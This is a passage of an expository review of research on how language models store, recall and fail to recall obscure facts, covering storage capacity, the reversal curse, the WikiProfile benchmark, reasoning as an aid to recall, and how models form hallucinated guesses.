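$$\log_2 67{,}200 + \log_2 200 + \log_2 300 + \log_2 100 + \log_2 263 \approx 16.0 + 7.6 + 8.2 + 6.6 + 8.0$$

or about 46.6 bits before rounding. Names and pronouns add a few more, which this calculation ignores. The biographies also give the city where each person works, but that costs nothing extra per person, because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters.

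The models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per weight when each appeared 100 times. Each appearance counts as one exposure, whatever the wording, so a single pass through a large web collection could easily supply a million exposures to the capital of the United States and none to Quenby's birthplace.

These experiments used only biographies as training text. In another set, seven of every eight training tokens were "junk" with no useful facts. At 100 exposures, this reduced capacity for the useful facts by a further factor of 20. The reduction was only a factor of 2 when every useful passage began with a special marker, similar to a web address showing that a page comes from Wikipedia. The table applies these rates to a model with 7 billion weights, at 46.6 bits per person.

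| Training condition | Bits per weight | People whose facts would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, no junk | 2 | 300 million |
| 100 exposures, no junk | 1 | 150 million |
| 100 exposures, junk, useful text marked | 0.5 | 75 million |
| 100 exposures, junk, nothing marked | 0.05 | 7.5 million |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that such a model could store 14 billion bits at the top rate, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. So lack of capacity is probably not the main reason a large model fails to answer questions about an obscure person. The high rates require each fact to appear a hundred or a thousand times in the training data, and most facts in the long tail don't. The figures also come from clean, artificial data, so they are a better guide to the effect of exposure than to how much any commercial model knows.

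### Why varied wording helps

Whether a model learns a fact depends on how the training text presents it, as well as how often it appears. In an earlier *Physics of Language Models* paper (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a model on biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about some of the people, and tested it with questions about the rest. The model answered more than 96.6% of the test questions correctly when the training text had five differently worded biographies of each person, with the sentences in shuffled order, compared with 9.7% when it had one fixed biography per person.

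Varied wording may help because recall relies on the hidden state at the end of the person's name. If the birthplace always follows the same words, the network can predict it from the whole passage, and training does little to link the birthplace to the name. When the wording and order vary, only the name and the kind of fact remain as consistent cues. A model trained on a fixed wording and order may still be able to complete the biography, in which case it has encoded the birthplace but doesn't retrieve it when asked.

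Mixing questions and answers into pretraining from the start raised accuracy on the single biographies to more than 85%, though Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test. Paraphrasing mattered less in the OLMo experiments. Word-for-word repetition produced larger gains at first, even on reworded test sentences, but it also led to faster forgetting, and after 2,000 steps the two methods were about level. Paraphrasing may have mattered less because OLMo had already learned to attach facts to names from much ordinary text, while the other model had been trained only on biographies.

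If varied wording does help, counting documents will overstate how much a model can learn about some obscure people. For example, fifty websites might carry the same obituary of Quenby. Developers who remove duplicate pages before training would keep only one of those copies.

### Regularities and exceptions in one network

The same weights have to store both general patterns and individual facts, and the two can conflict. Most people with Norwegian names were born in Norway, but a particular person with a Norwegian name may have been born in Buenos Aires. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies this conflict in a mathematical model simple enough to solve.

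Each training example in their model is a long list of random numbers $x$ with a label of $+1$ or $-1$. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, a hidden rule sets the label:

$$y = \text{sign}\left(\frac{w_\star \cdot x}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

$w_\star$ is the same for all examples, and $d$ is the length of the list. With probability $\varepsilon$, the label is a coin toss, called a "fact". The training data doesn't mark which labels are facts. The learner has to apply the rule to new inputs and also reproduce the coin tosses from training.

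A simple linear learner can't both learn the rule perfectly and memorize the facts. If it recovered $w_\star$ exactly, it would get half the facts wrong, because their labels are random and the rule can't predict them. Changing the weights to fit the facts makes it apply the rule less accurately.

More flexible learners can avoid most of this conflict. One type that the researchers analyse compares a new input with every stored example and adds up their labels with suitable weights. The comparison has two parts,

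$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2$$

where $\rho$ is the similarity of the two inputs. It is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For two unrelated lists of 10,000 numbers, $\rho$ is typically around 0.01, so $\rho^2$ is only 0.0001. The squared part is therefore almost silent unless the learner meets the very same example again, and it can store an exception without disturbing other answers. The first part adds up small similarities over all the examples, which brings out the rule. The ratio of $\mu_1$ to $\mu_\star$ sets how the learner divides its capacity between the two jobs.

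Farné and colleagues analysed a case in which 10% of the labels were facts and there was too little training data for any method to get below 20.1% error on new inputs. One flexible learner reached 20.3% at its best setting, and at other settings it fit the facts almost perfectly while still applying the rule well. A second flexible learner, with a different balance between the two parts, couldn't do both well. Stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights, steadily worsened the fit to the facts but improved performance on the rule up to a point.

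This theory is about lists of random numbers, but two people's names can share tokens, so a language model probably can't keep its exceptions as separate as this learner does. The learner can also go over the same examples until it fits them as well as it can, while pretraining may show a rare fact only once or twice. Still, the theory explains how a single network can learn patterns well and also store exceptions. In the theory, the network uses the rule to answer for any input it has not stored.

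### Whether scale alone closes the gap

Larger models might be expected to know more rare facts, because they have more room and because the larger OLMo model gained more from each encounter. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of BLOOM's size, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of weights by the same factor. They estimated that BLOOM would need more than $10^{18}$ weights to match people who have the source text, or a strong system trained for the task, though their introduction puts the figure at $10^{15}$. Extrapolations this long are rough, but even the lower figure is about 600 times the size of the largest open model in the most recent test of the question.

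*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the total number of weights predicted accuracy better than the number in use. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that such models lost little storage capacity.

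More surprisingly, better training methods apparently haven't improved recall of obscure facts the way they have improved reasoning. On reasoning benchmarks, newer models match much larger older ones. If factual recall had followed the same trend, accuracy at a given model size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Li measured a rise of 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

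The results warrant some caution because they come from a single-author preprint. To remove ambiguous questions, Li dropped those that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, but this filter also favours questions on which accuracy rises with model size. The scoring also counts abstentions as wrong answers, so a model that often declines to answer appears to know less than it does.

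Newer models can clearly recall more obscure facts than older ones could. For several years, Li has asked new models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognised the contest but invented the names of its challenges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones in February 2025, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from more than one year. But when asked about computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations, even a model with 1.6 trillion weights could not reliably give both their field and one real piece of their work.

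More text of the same kind may not help models much with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training collections from different groups and found that facts common in one tended to be common in the others, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. A larger web crawl would mention everyone more often, but it would still mention obscure people far less than well-known ones. Scaling up therefore seems to let models learn rarer facts, but some would still be too rare to learn, and it can't help with a fact that no training document contains.

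Search can reverse this pattern. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, the models did better on questions about rare facts than on questions about common ones. In the PopQA study, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion weights and a search tool outperformed davinci-003 without one on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. For popular subjects, search sometimes made large models less accurate, because the passage it returned was misleading and the model could have answered correctly without it.

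## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model can encode a fact and still fail a simple question about it. To measure how often this happens in large commercial models, Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, with and without "thinking", by which they mean any reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The inner workings of most of these models are private, so they define storage and recall only by how a model answers.

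### Ten questions about one fact

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the group Friends Again. The ten questions test three abilities.

- *Encoding.* The model sees the opening of the Wikipedia article, which stops just before Paterson's name, and has to continue it. In another version, the passage ends with a question about the bassist.
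- *Recall.* The model answers four questions without the article. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions ask for the band. Each pair has one question in the article's wording and one in more natural wording.
- *Recognition.* The model answers the same four questions as multiple choice, with four options each.

The model answers every question eight times, and another model grades the answers. The grade for question $q$ is

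$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ is the number of correct answers and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. Partly correct answers and refusals don't count. A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5. It *encodes* a fact if it passes either encoding test, and *knows* a fact if it passes all four recall questions. The encoding tests always run without thinking, so that the model has less chance to work out an answer it hasn't stored.

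These results put each fact into one of five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
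| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 thus encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% directly, and still missed 11–12% with thinking.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger improves storage more than recall. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion weights reduced encoding failures from 85% to 23% of all facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But the larger model had encoded far more facts, and the share of those it failed to recall fell from about 90% to 41%, so size seems to have helped with recall too.

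Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, because a model needs to pass only one of two encoding tests but all four recall questions. On direct questions alone, GPT-5 without thinking recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. The figure drops to about 65% when the model must also answer the reverse questions, so about half of its failures involved only the reverse direction. The pass threshold matters less, because the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when it was raised from 0.5 to 0.99.

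### Could the context give the answer away?

The encoding tests supply about 100 words of the article, which the tested model might use to guess an answer it has never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by using a model to select only answers that were hard to guess from the preceding text. For example, they instructed it to reject "South Africa" as the answer to "Airlink is based in Johannesburg, ...".

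The same instructions list "tennis player" as an excellent choice for completing "Liam Tarquin Broady ... is a British professional ...". A model could easily guess that without having read anything about Broady. Later checks removed many candidates, and Bobby Paterson's name would be very hard to guess, so it isn't clear how many guessable answers remain.

The paper reports no baseline for guessing, such as a model's score on similar passages about things it can't have read about. The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts, so a weak model can't have guessed more than that, but a stronger model guesses better. GPT-5's recall failures with thinking come to about one fact in eight, and a modest number of lucky completions could account for many of them. Guessing is much less likely to explain all of the 34% that it missed without thinking. In about half of those cases, GPT-5 had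 answered both direct questions without the article, so it probably had the fact.

### Popular and unpopular subjects

Calderon and colleagues also used the benchmark to compare facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the unpopular ones. The gap was larger for recall. Of the facts it had encoded, the model directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and only 63.3% of the unpopular ones.

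Multiplying these rates shows that little of the difference comes from storage. Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled about 60% of all the unpopular facts. If it had encoded them as often as the popular facts but recalled them no better, that figure would have risen only to 63%. The gap in encoding was much larger in small models such as Gemma 3 4B, which fits the older studies that linked accuracy to the number of training documents.

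But facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia are still far from the rarest. WikiProfile takes all its facts from the opening summaries of articles, and Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to prioritize it in training. They describe its facts as relatively prominent and say that the findings may not apply to other sources. Li's questions about little-cited computer scientists probably test rarer facts. The 95–98% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many obscure facts a model has stored.

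### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) had already described the difficulty older models have with reverse questions. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each fact. The name always came before the description for some celebrities and always after it for others.

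GPT-3 gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time when the description had come first in training, and 0% of the time when the name had come first. In the second case, the right name was no more probable than another celebrity's name chosen at random, so the training had no measurable effect on the model's ability to get from the description to the name.

A similar gap appears with real people. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. This evidence is weaker than the fine-tuning experiment because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training text mentions each pair in each order. Models can reverse a fact when it is stated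 in the prompt.

The account of recall given earlier suggests that this failure occurs because sentences that begin with "Daphne Barrington" train the network to add her film to the hidden state of her name, but not to add her name to the hidden state of the film's title. The training objective also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversed test where Llama scored 0%.

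Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) say in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, presumably because many rare facts seldom appear in both orders. They trained the model on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names left intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

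In WikiProfile, GPT-5 without thinking recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. When the questions were multiple choice, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that models store the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

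An experiment in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) supports a different reading. It fine-tuned six open models on Berglund's celebrity names and descriptions. When the name came first in training, the models correctly answered at most 4% of open questions asking for a name, but 65–78% of the same questions when given four options. When the description came first, they answered at least 84% of the open questions correctly, but scored close to the 25% expected from chance when choosing from four names.

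The models did well on multiple choice only when training had put the name before the description, so the format does not simply make stored facts easier to retrieve. Lin and colleagues think that models start from the names in the options and recall what they know about each one. When the researchers asked four models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact usually began with a name. Starting from a name does not help a model recall a fact if training put the description first, and in one such case a model credited a symphony to the wrong composer on the list.

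The same process could explain the WikiProfile result. A model given "Love and Money" as an option can recall the band's members in the usual direction and check whether Bobby Paterson is one of them. It can also eliminate "Friends Again", another option, because the question says the band's founders had left that group. The recognition results are good evidence that the model has stored something about the fact, but they don't show that it has stored the reverse association.

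### Recognising an answer before producing it

Models are often better at judging a proposed answer than at producing one, which is called the generation-verification gap. To study how this gap arises, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to generate the original facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.

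So models seem to need less exposure to recognise a fact than to recall it. This makes the division between stored and missing facts less sharp than the five profiles suggest. If a fact is weakly stored, the right answer may be more probable than the three alternatives in a multiple-choice question but less probable than some other answer in an open question. In the OLMo experiments, too, each mention of a fact could raise its probability without changing the model's answer. Some recall failures may therefore come from weak storage, which more exposure would help, rather than from a failure to reach a well-stored fact. WikiProfile's encoding tests do require more than recognition, because the model has to produce the answer itself.

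Models also make errors when they verify answers. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models with a new answer to an old question, the models generated the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. On basketball scores from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If these errors are independent and a user proposes one correct and one false score, the model will accept only the correct one about 70% of the time ($0.80 \times 0.88$).

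### Learning how to retrieve

Training can also teach a model how to retrieve facts, separately from the facts themselves. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) showed this by training two copies of a small model on invented countries and capitals in two stages. In the first stage, one copy was trained on a set of facts written only as statements ("The capital of A is B"), and the other on the same facts written as statements and in four other forms, including questions and commands. In the second stage, both copies learned the same new facts, all written as statements.

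Both copies completed the new statements more than 99% of the time. But when the prompt was a list item ("- Capital of X:"), a form neither had seen in training, the copy that had seen only statements scored 0.0% and the other scored 97.7%. Training the statements-only copy four times as long on the new facts left its score at zero.

The problem was in the hidden state just before the answer. When Jang and colleagues replaced it with the hidden state from the matching statement, accuracy on the list form rose from 0% to 96.3%. Replacing the state at the country's name had no effect. The model probably had the capital available at the country's name but did not extract it at the end of this kind of prompt.

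The practice in the first stage didn't have to use true facts. Practising on capitals paired with the wrong countries raised accuracy on the list form to 64%, and practising on currencies raised it to 90%. Post-training may help an assistant in the same way, since it exposes the model to many kinds of request. That could explain why rewording a question made no significant difference in WikiProfile, though the main experiments here used a model with only 410 million weights.

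### Why reasoning helps recall

Step-by-step reasoning helped models recall facts even when the question had no steps to work through, such as one about a band's bassist. Models trained for reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not recall without thinking. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest, and it reduced Gemini 3 Pro's gap between popular and unpopular facts from 21 points to 12.5.

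Thinking recovered far fewer of the facts that a model had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues put the share at 5–15% in an August 2026 summary but at 5–20% in the text of their paper, where the figures for GPT-5 mini work out to about 19%. These percentages are based on few facts. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had encoded all but about 40 of the 2,150.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why reasoning improves answers. Reasoning might make answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by luck. But models trained for reasoning gave the right answer more consistently with thinking than without it, which luck would not produce. A model might also infer the answer from other facts, such as that a band from Manchester probably played at a well-known Manchester club, which would explain some successes on facts it had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues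 think that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has encoded, because most of the gains are on those facts and the answers need no chain of inference. Guessable answers could still account for some of this pattern, since a model is more likely both to pass the encoding test on them and to work them out by reasoning.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested how reasoning could have this effect by comparing the same models with reasoning on and off on short factual questions. Part of the benefit came simply from producing more tokens. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single copy of the sentence helped less. Each extra token gives the network another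 pass through its layers before it must answer, but on the first set the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

Filler never matched real reasoning over repeated attempts, so the content must matter too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave the answer away, and supplied the rest as context with reasoning turned off. These facts improved recall much more than meaningless text of a similar length, an effect the researchers call factual priming. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model first answered "Jitari Malla". Given the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra.

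Such a list also resembles the text in which a model would have learned the answer. Priming may work partly by recreating the kind of context that WikiProfile's encoding tests supply, which would explain why it helps more with stored facts than with missing ones. The Nepal example is ambiguous, however, because a model could also work out the tenth king by counting along the list.

Reasoning models don't by default reason in the way that most helps recall, according to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), which compared four of them with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. Reinforcement learning could teach them to reason better for recall. Calderon and colleagues found that asking the Gemma models to reason, which they had not been specially trained to do, made them more likely to give a right answer at least once but less consistent.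 Davidson and colleagues tested models on sports scores, share prices and lottery numbers, and found that extra reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to how often the models answered correctly. A basketball score may have few related facts that could lead a model to it.

Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer, because the model may invent the facts it uses as context. Gekhman and colleagues checked these intermediate facts with web search. On the harder set of questions, 41.4% of final answers were right when all the intermediate facts were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the easier set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably cause both kinds of error, but the gap shrank without disappearing when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only the attempts whose intermediate facts were all correct would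 have raised accuracy on the harder set from 27.9% to 31.3%. A model working from its weights alone could not select attempts this way, because the selection relied on search.

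## How an answer is built when nothing is recalled

When a model can't recall a fact, the question usually still narrows the possible answers. A pattern-based guess can draw on the relation being asked about, the form of the name, or a similar but more familiar fact. Models often combine these sources, but most experiments isolate one at a time.

### Guesses that ignore the subject

The crudest guess depends only on the relation. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, looked for such guesses in BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. They used LAMA, a test that Petroni and colleagues built from fill-in-the-blank sentences. A few answers are very common in LAMA, so always giving the most common answer for each relation would score about 22%.

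Cao and colleagues then built a second test with the same 41 relations, in which all the answers to a relation were equally frequent. The same strategy would score less than 2% on this test. But BERT's answers hardly changed. The five answers it gave most often for each relation made up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and 52% on the new test, where any five answers could be right for at most about 8% of the questions. BERT's score fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

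The researchers also hid the subject, so that BERT saw only "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, the resulting distribution of answers had a correlation above 0.6 with the one BERT produced when it could see the subjects. They call this guided guessing, in which the wording suggests the answers and the subject has only a moderate influence. This explains why some odd prompts did well. When BERT had to name where people had worked, the prompt "x was born in y" scored 40% on LAMA, while "x used to work in y" scored 11%, because the first prompt produced a mix of cities closer to the mix of correct answers.

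Cao and colleagues conclude that models like BERT are not reliable knowledge bases. But guessing from the relation alone can't explain a score of 16.5% on the second test. The rest must come from stored facts about the subjects or hints in their names.

### Linear relations

*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, by Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), proposes a way for newer models to form such guesses, and a reason why some relations invite more of them than others. It builds on an earlier finding that, for some relations, a single formula approximately turns the hidden state of any subject into the hidden state of its object:

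$$\hat{o} = W_r s + b_r$$

Here $s$ is the subject's hidden state in a middle layer, averaged over the tokens of the name, and $\hat{o}$ is the predicted state of the object in a late layer. The matrix $W_r$ and the vector $b_r$ are the same for every subject of relation $r$. A formula of this form is called an affine map.

Lu and colleagues fitted a map for each relation on three quarters of a set of real facts and tested it on the rest. They scored the relation's linearity as

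$$\Delta\cos = \text{average of } \big[\cos(\hat{o}, o) - \cos(s, o)\big]$$

where $o$ is the actual state of the correct object. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To take invented numbers, if a landmark's state has a cosine of 0.05 with its country's state and the map raises this to 0.95, the improvement is 0.90. The score was 0.94 for the country of a landmark but only 0.62 for the chief executive of a company.

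An affine map gives an output for any input, including the hidden state of a name that the model has never seen. The fitting method also makes the map send the average subject exactly to the average object:

$$W_r \bar{s} + b_r = \bar{o}$$

If the hidden state of an unfamiliar name encodes little more than that the name belongs to a building, the map should send it near the middle of the region where countries lie. Lu and colleagues hypothesize that this makes a plausible answer easy to produce, which makes it harder for the model to detect that it lacks the fact.

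The SyntHal question set was built to test this. Its 3,000 questions cover 15 relations, with 200 invented subjects for each. The subjects were assembled from lists of name parts, and a check against Wikipedia and Wikidata flagged only five questions. The assistants Gemma, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, answered the questions. Any specific answer counted as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate was the share of replies that gave one.

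Relations that were more linear had higher hallucination rates in all four models. Across the 15 relations, the correlation was 0.58 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen, 0.66 for Gemma and 0.84 for Mistral. It was also 0.58 for a much larger Mistral model with 123 billion weights. That model gave a specific answer about two thirds of the time.

A model placed "Tedoso Hall", one of the invented subjects, in the United States. On Lu and colleagues' hypothesis, the name looks like a building's, the relation points to the region of countries, and the United States is an easy country to reach there. This process helps less with the chief executive of "Dalete Systems". Each company has its own chief executive, so a map fitted to other companies gives little information about who runs this one, and the model should be more likely to decline. It nevertheless answered "Golan Vekstein", a name that seems to be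 invented, like the company.

The contrast between real countries and made-up people also appeared when questions were about real subjects. Lu and colleagues examined 13,960 answers that didn't match the recorded fact and judged 81% of them plausible answers of the right kind, such as a real country when asked for one. This share tended to be higher for more linear relations (correlations of 0.75 to 0.82). For less linear relations, the models more often invented someone, such as a "Salomon Menuhin" as the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin.

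All of this evidence is correlational. Lu and colleagues fitted the maps to real facts and did not check whether applying them to the invented subjects gives the answers the models produced. They also did not alter the hidden states to see whether the answers changed. Another explanation is that relations with few likely answers are both easy to fit with a map and easy to guess. When the researchers controlled for the effective number of answers, linearity still had a positive effect, but it was no longer statistically significant ($p = 0.09$). It stayed significant under five other controls for the range of answers. The two explanations are hard to separate with only 15 relations.

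Linear relations also have an advantage, since the models' specific answers about real subjects were more accurate for more linear relations. The shared structure may make these facts easier to learn, or it may produce better guesses.

Having a guess available doesn't mean that the model will give it. The main SyntHal runs told the models to answer with a single short phrase, and Llama hallucinated on 20.5% of questions. Without this instruction, its rate was 0.1%, while Qwen's fell from 87% to 27%. When the researchers told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know, three of the four almost never hallucinated, and Mistral did so 4% of the time. (Fine-tuning can also teach a model a default guess, which a later section takes up.)

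### Cues in the name

Once the relation has narrowed the answer to a country or a language, the network still has to choose one. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) reports one hypothesis that a model picks the word of the right type that is most similar to the subject. For an unfamiliar person, the similarity may come mostly from the name.

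*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports what BERT answered when asked for the native languages of four French-speaking actors. BERT correctly answered French for Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and Albanian for Orane Demazis. Given these three errors, the correct answer about Marais no longer looks like knowledge.

To measure how much BERT gained from such cues, Poerner and colleagues removed questions with helpful names from LAMA. They first deleted those whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as the maker of the Apple Watch. For people, they had BERT complete sentences such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". If the right answer was among BERT's top three predictions for either the first name or the surname, they deleted the question. This removed 58% of the questions about native languages and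 56% of those about nationality.

BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after the second, so most of the loss came from names that contain the answer. When the researchers replaced each name with a vector computed from Wikipedia's text and links about that subject, the filters lowered the score by less than one point, from 29.1% to 28.2%, so the remaining questions were not simply harder.

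A name is much more useful for guessing some facts about a person than others. It can suggest their language or nationality, and perhaps roughly when they were born, since first names go in and out of fashion, but it gives little indication of their employer or exact date of birth. The overall drop of nine points therefore understates the effect on questions about nationality and overstates it on many others.

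### When a better-known fact takes over

A guess can also come from a fact that the model knows well and that shares most of its wording with the question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this knowledge overshadowing. Suppose a question contains two conditions, $A$ and $B$. Condition $A$ overshadows $B$ if adding $B$ hardly changes the probabilities of the answers $y$:

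$$p(y \mid A, B) \approx p(y \mid A)$$

When the researchers asked OLMo for outstanding female AI scientists, for example, its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The model had followed "AI scientists" and ignored "female". In OLMo's public training text, the researchers counted 431 mentions of the more common combination and none of the rarer one. The model may therefore have had no rare fact for the more common one to overshadow.

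Their fine-tuning experiments avoid this problem because the models were trained on the rare facts. The training data paired each group of rare statements with 10 to 100 times as many similar statements that had a different answer. The researchers divided how often a model gave the popular answer to a rare question by how often it gave that answer to the popular question, where it was correct. For questions about where an event took place, this relative hallucination rate in Llama 2 7B was 51% when popular statements outnumbered rare ones 10 to 1, and 74% at 100 to 1. When the statements were random strings of tokens, the rate rose from 79% to 100%. The models probably struggled to store these exceptions because the rare and popular prompts share most of their tokens, unlike the nearly unrelated inputs in Farné and colleagues' theory.

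In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to the relative hallucination rate $R$:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the ratio of popular to rare statements, and $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants. Raising the ratio from 5:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as much to the rate as raising it from 50:1 to 100:1. Formulas of the same form describe the effects of model size and relative length. Relative length is the combined length of the shared and distinctive words divided by the length of the distinctive words. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinctive word is "singer" and the other six words are shared, so the relative length is $(6+1)/1 = 7$. A model completed this sentence with "Kim Jong Un".

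The researchers also saw the effect of length when they asked GPT-4o two questions about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box. When the question was short, the model gave the cat a 0% chance of being alive. When the word "dead" was part of a longer description of the box, it gave 50%, the answer to the famous version of the puzzle.

The effect of size is more surprising, because larger models recall more rare facts. Both can be true if a larger model stores more facts but also applies frequent patterns more strongly. The trend was weak in the 2024 experiments with random tokens, where the average rate was 77% for a Pythia model with 160 million weights and 82% for one with 2.8 billion, and did not rise steadily at the sizes between them.

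An overshadowed fact may still be in the weights. To find ignored words, Zhang and colleagues masked parts of a question in turn. If the model's predictions hardly changed when "African" disappeared from "Who is a famous African researcher in machine learning area?", the word was having little effect. For each possible next token $y$ that remained likely under both versions, they then computed a new score from the full question $X$ and the masked question $X'$:

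$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X')$$

This method lowers the score of answers that are likely even without the ignored word. On a test made of random tokens, it raised Llama 2 7B's share of exactly correct answers from 21% to 47% without further training. In the cases it corrected, the model had probably encoded the rare answer but failed to recall it.

The evidence for large commercial models is a few examples. In one, DeepSeek-V3 was asked who wrote a paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title, and it named Kaplan, who wrote a different, famous paper on scaling laws. Without access to the training text, nobody outside the company can calculate how much more often the famous paper appeared in it.

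### Repetition, degenerate text and hallucination

A model that lacks a fact doesn't always produce a convincing guess. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) found three kinds of behaviour in models that run out of facts in the middle of a list. A model may repeat an earlier item word for word, hallucinate a new item, or produce degenerate text, which follows a pattern with small changes, such as a series of almost identical titles.

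Most of their experiments used lists that called for more items than exist, such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", when there are only five. Small models from the Pythia family mostly repeated themselves. Larger ones repeated themselves less and recalled more correct items, but also hallucinated more. A similar shift occurred during training. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights mainly repeated items after its first 2 to 4 billion tokens, but later in training it replaced many of these repetitions with correct or invented items. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, generally shifted models further from repetition toward correct and invented items.

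The researchers also asked for works by people who don't exist, such as 25 manga by "Haru Tanemura". None of the Pythia models abstained. Invented titles made up about 15% of the items from models with fewer than a billion weights and more than 30% from larger ones. A likely reason for the difference is that a model has to learn what manga titles look like before it can invent a convincing one, whereas copying the previous line takes much less knowledge.

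Within a single list, Pythia-12B almost always gave correct items first, then invented some, and finally repeated itself. Other models followed the same order. Choosing tokens more randomly reduced repetition, but it led to fewer correct answers and more hallucinations, which are harder to notice than repetition.

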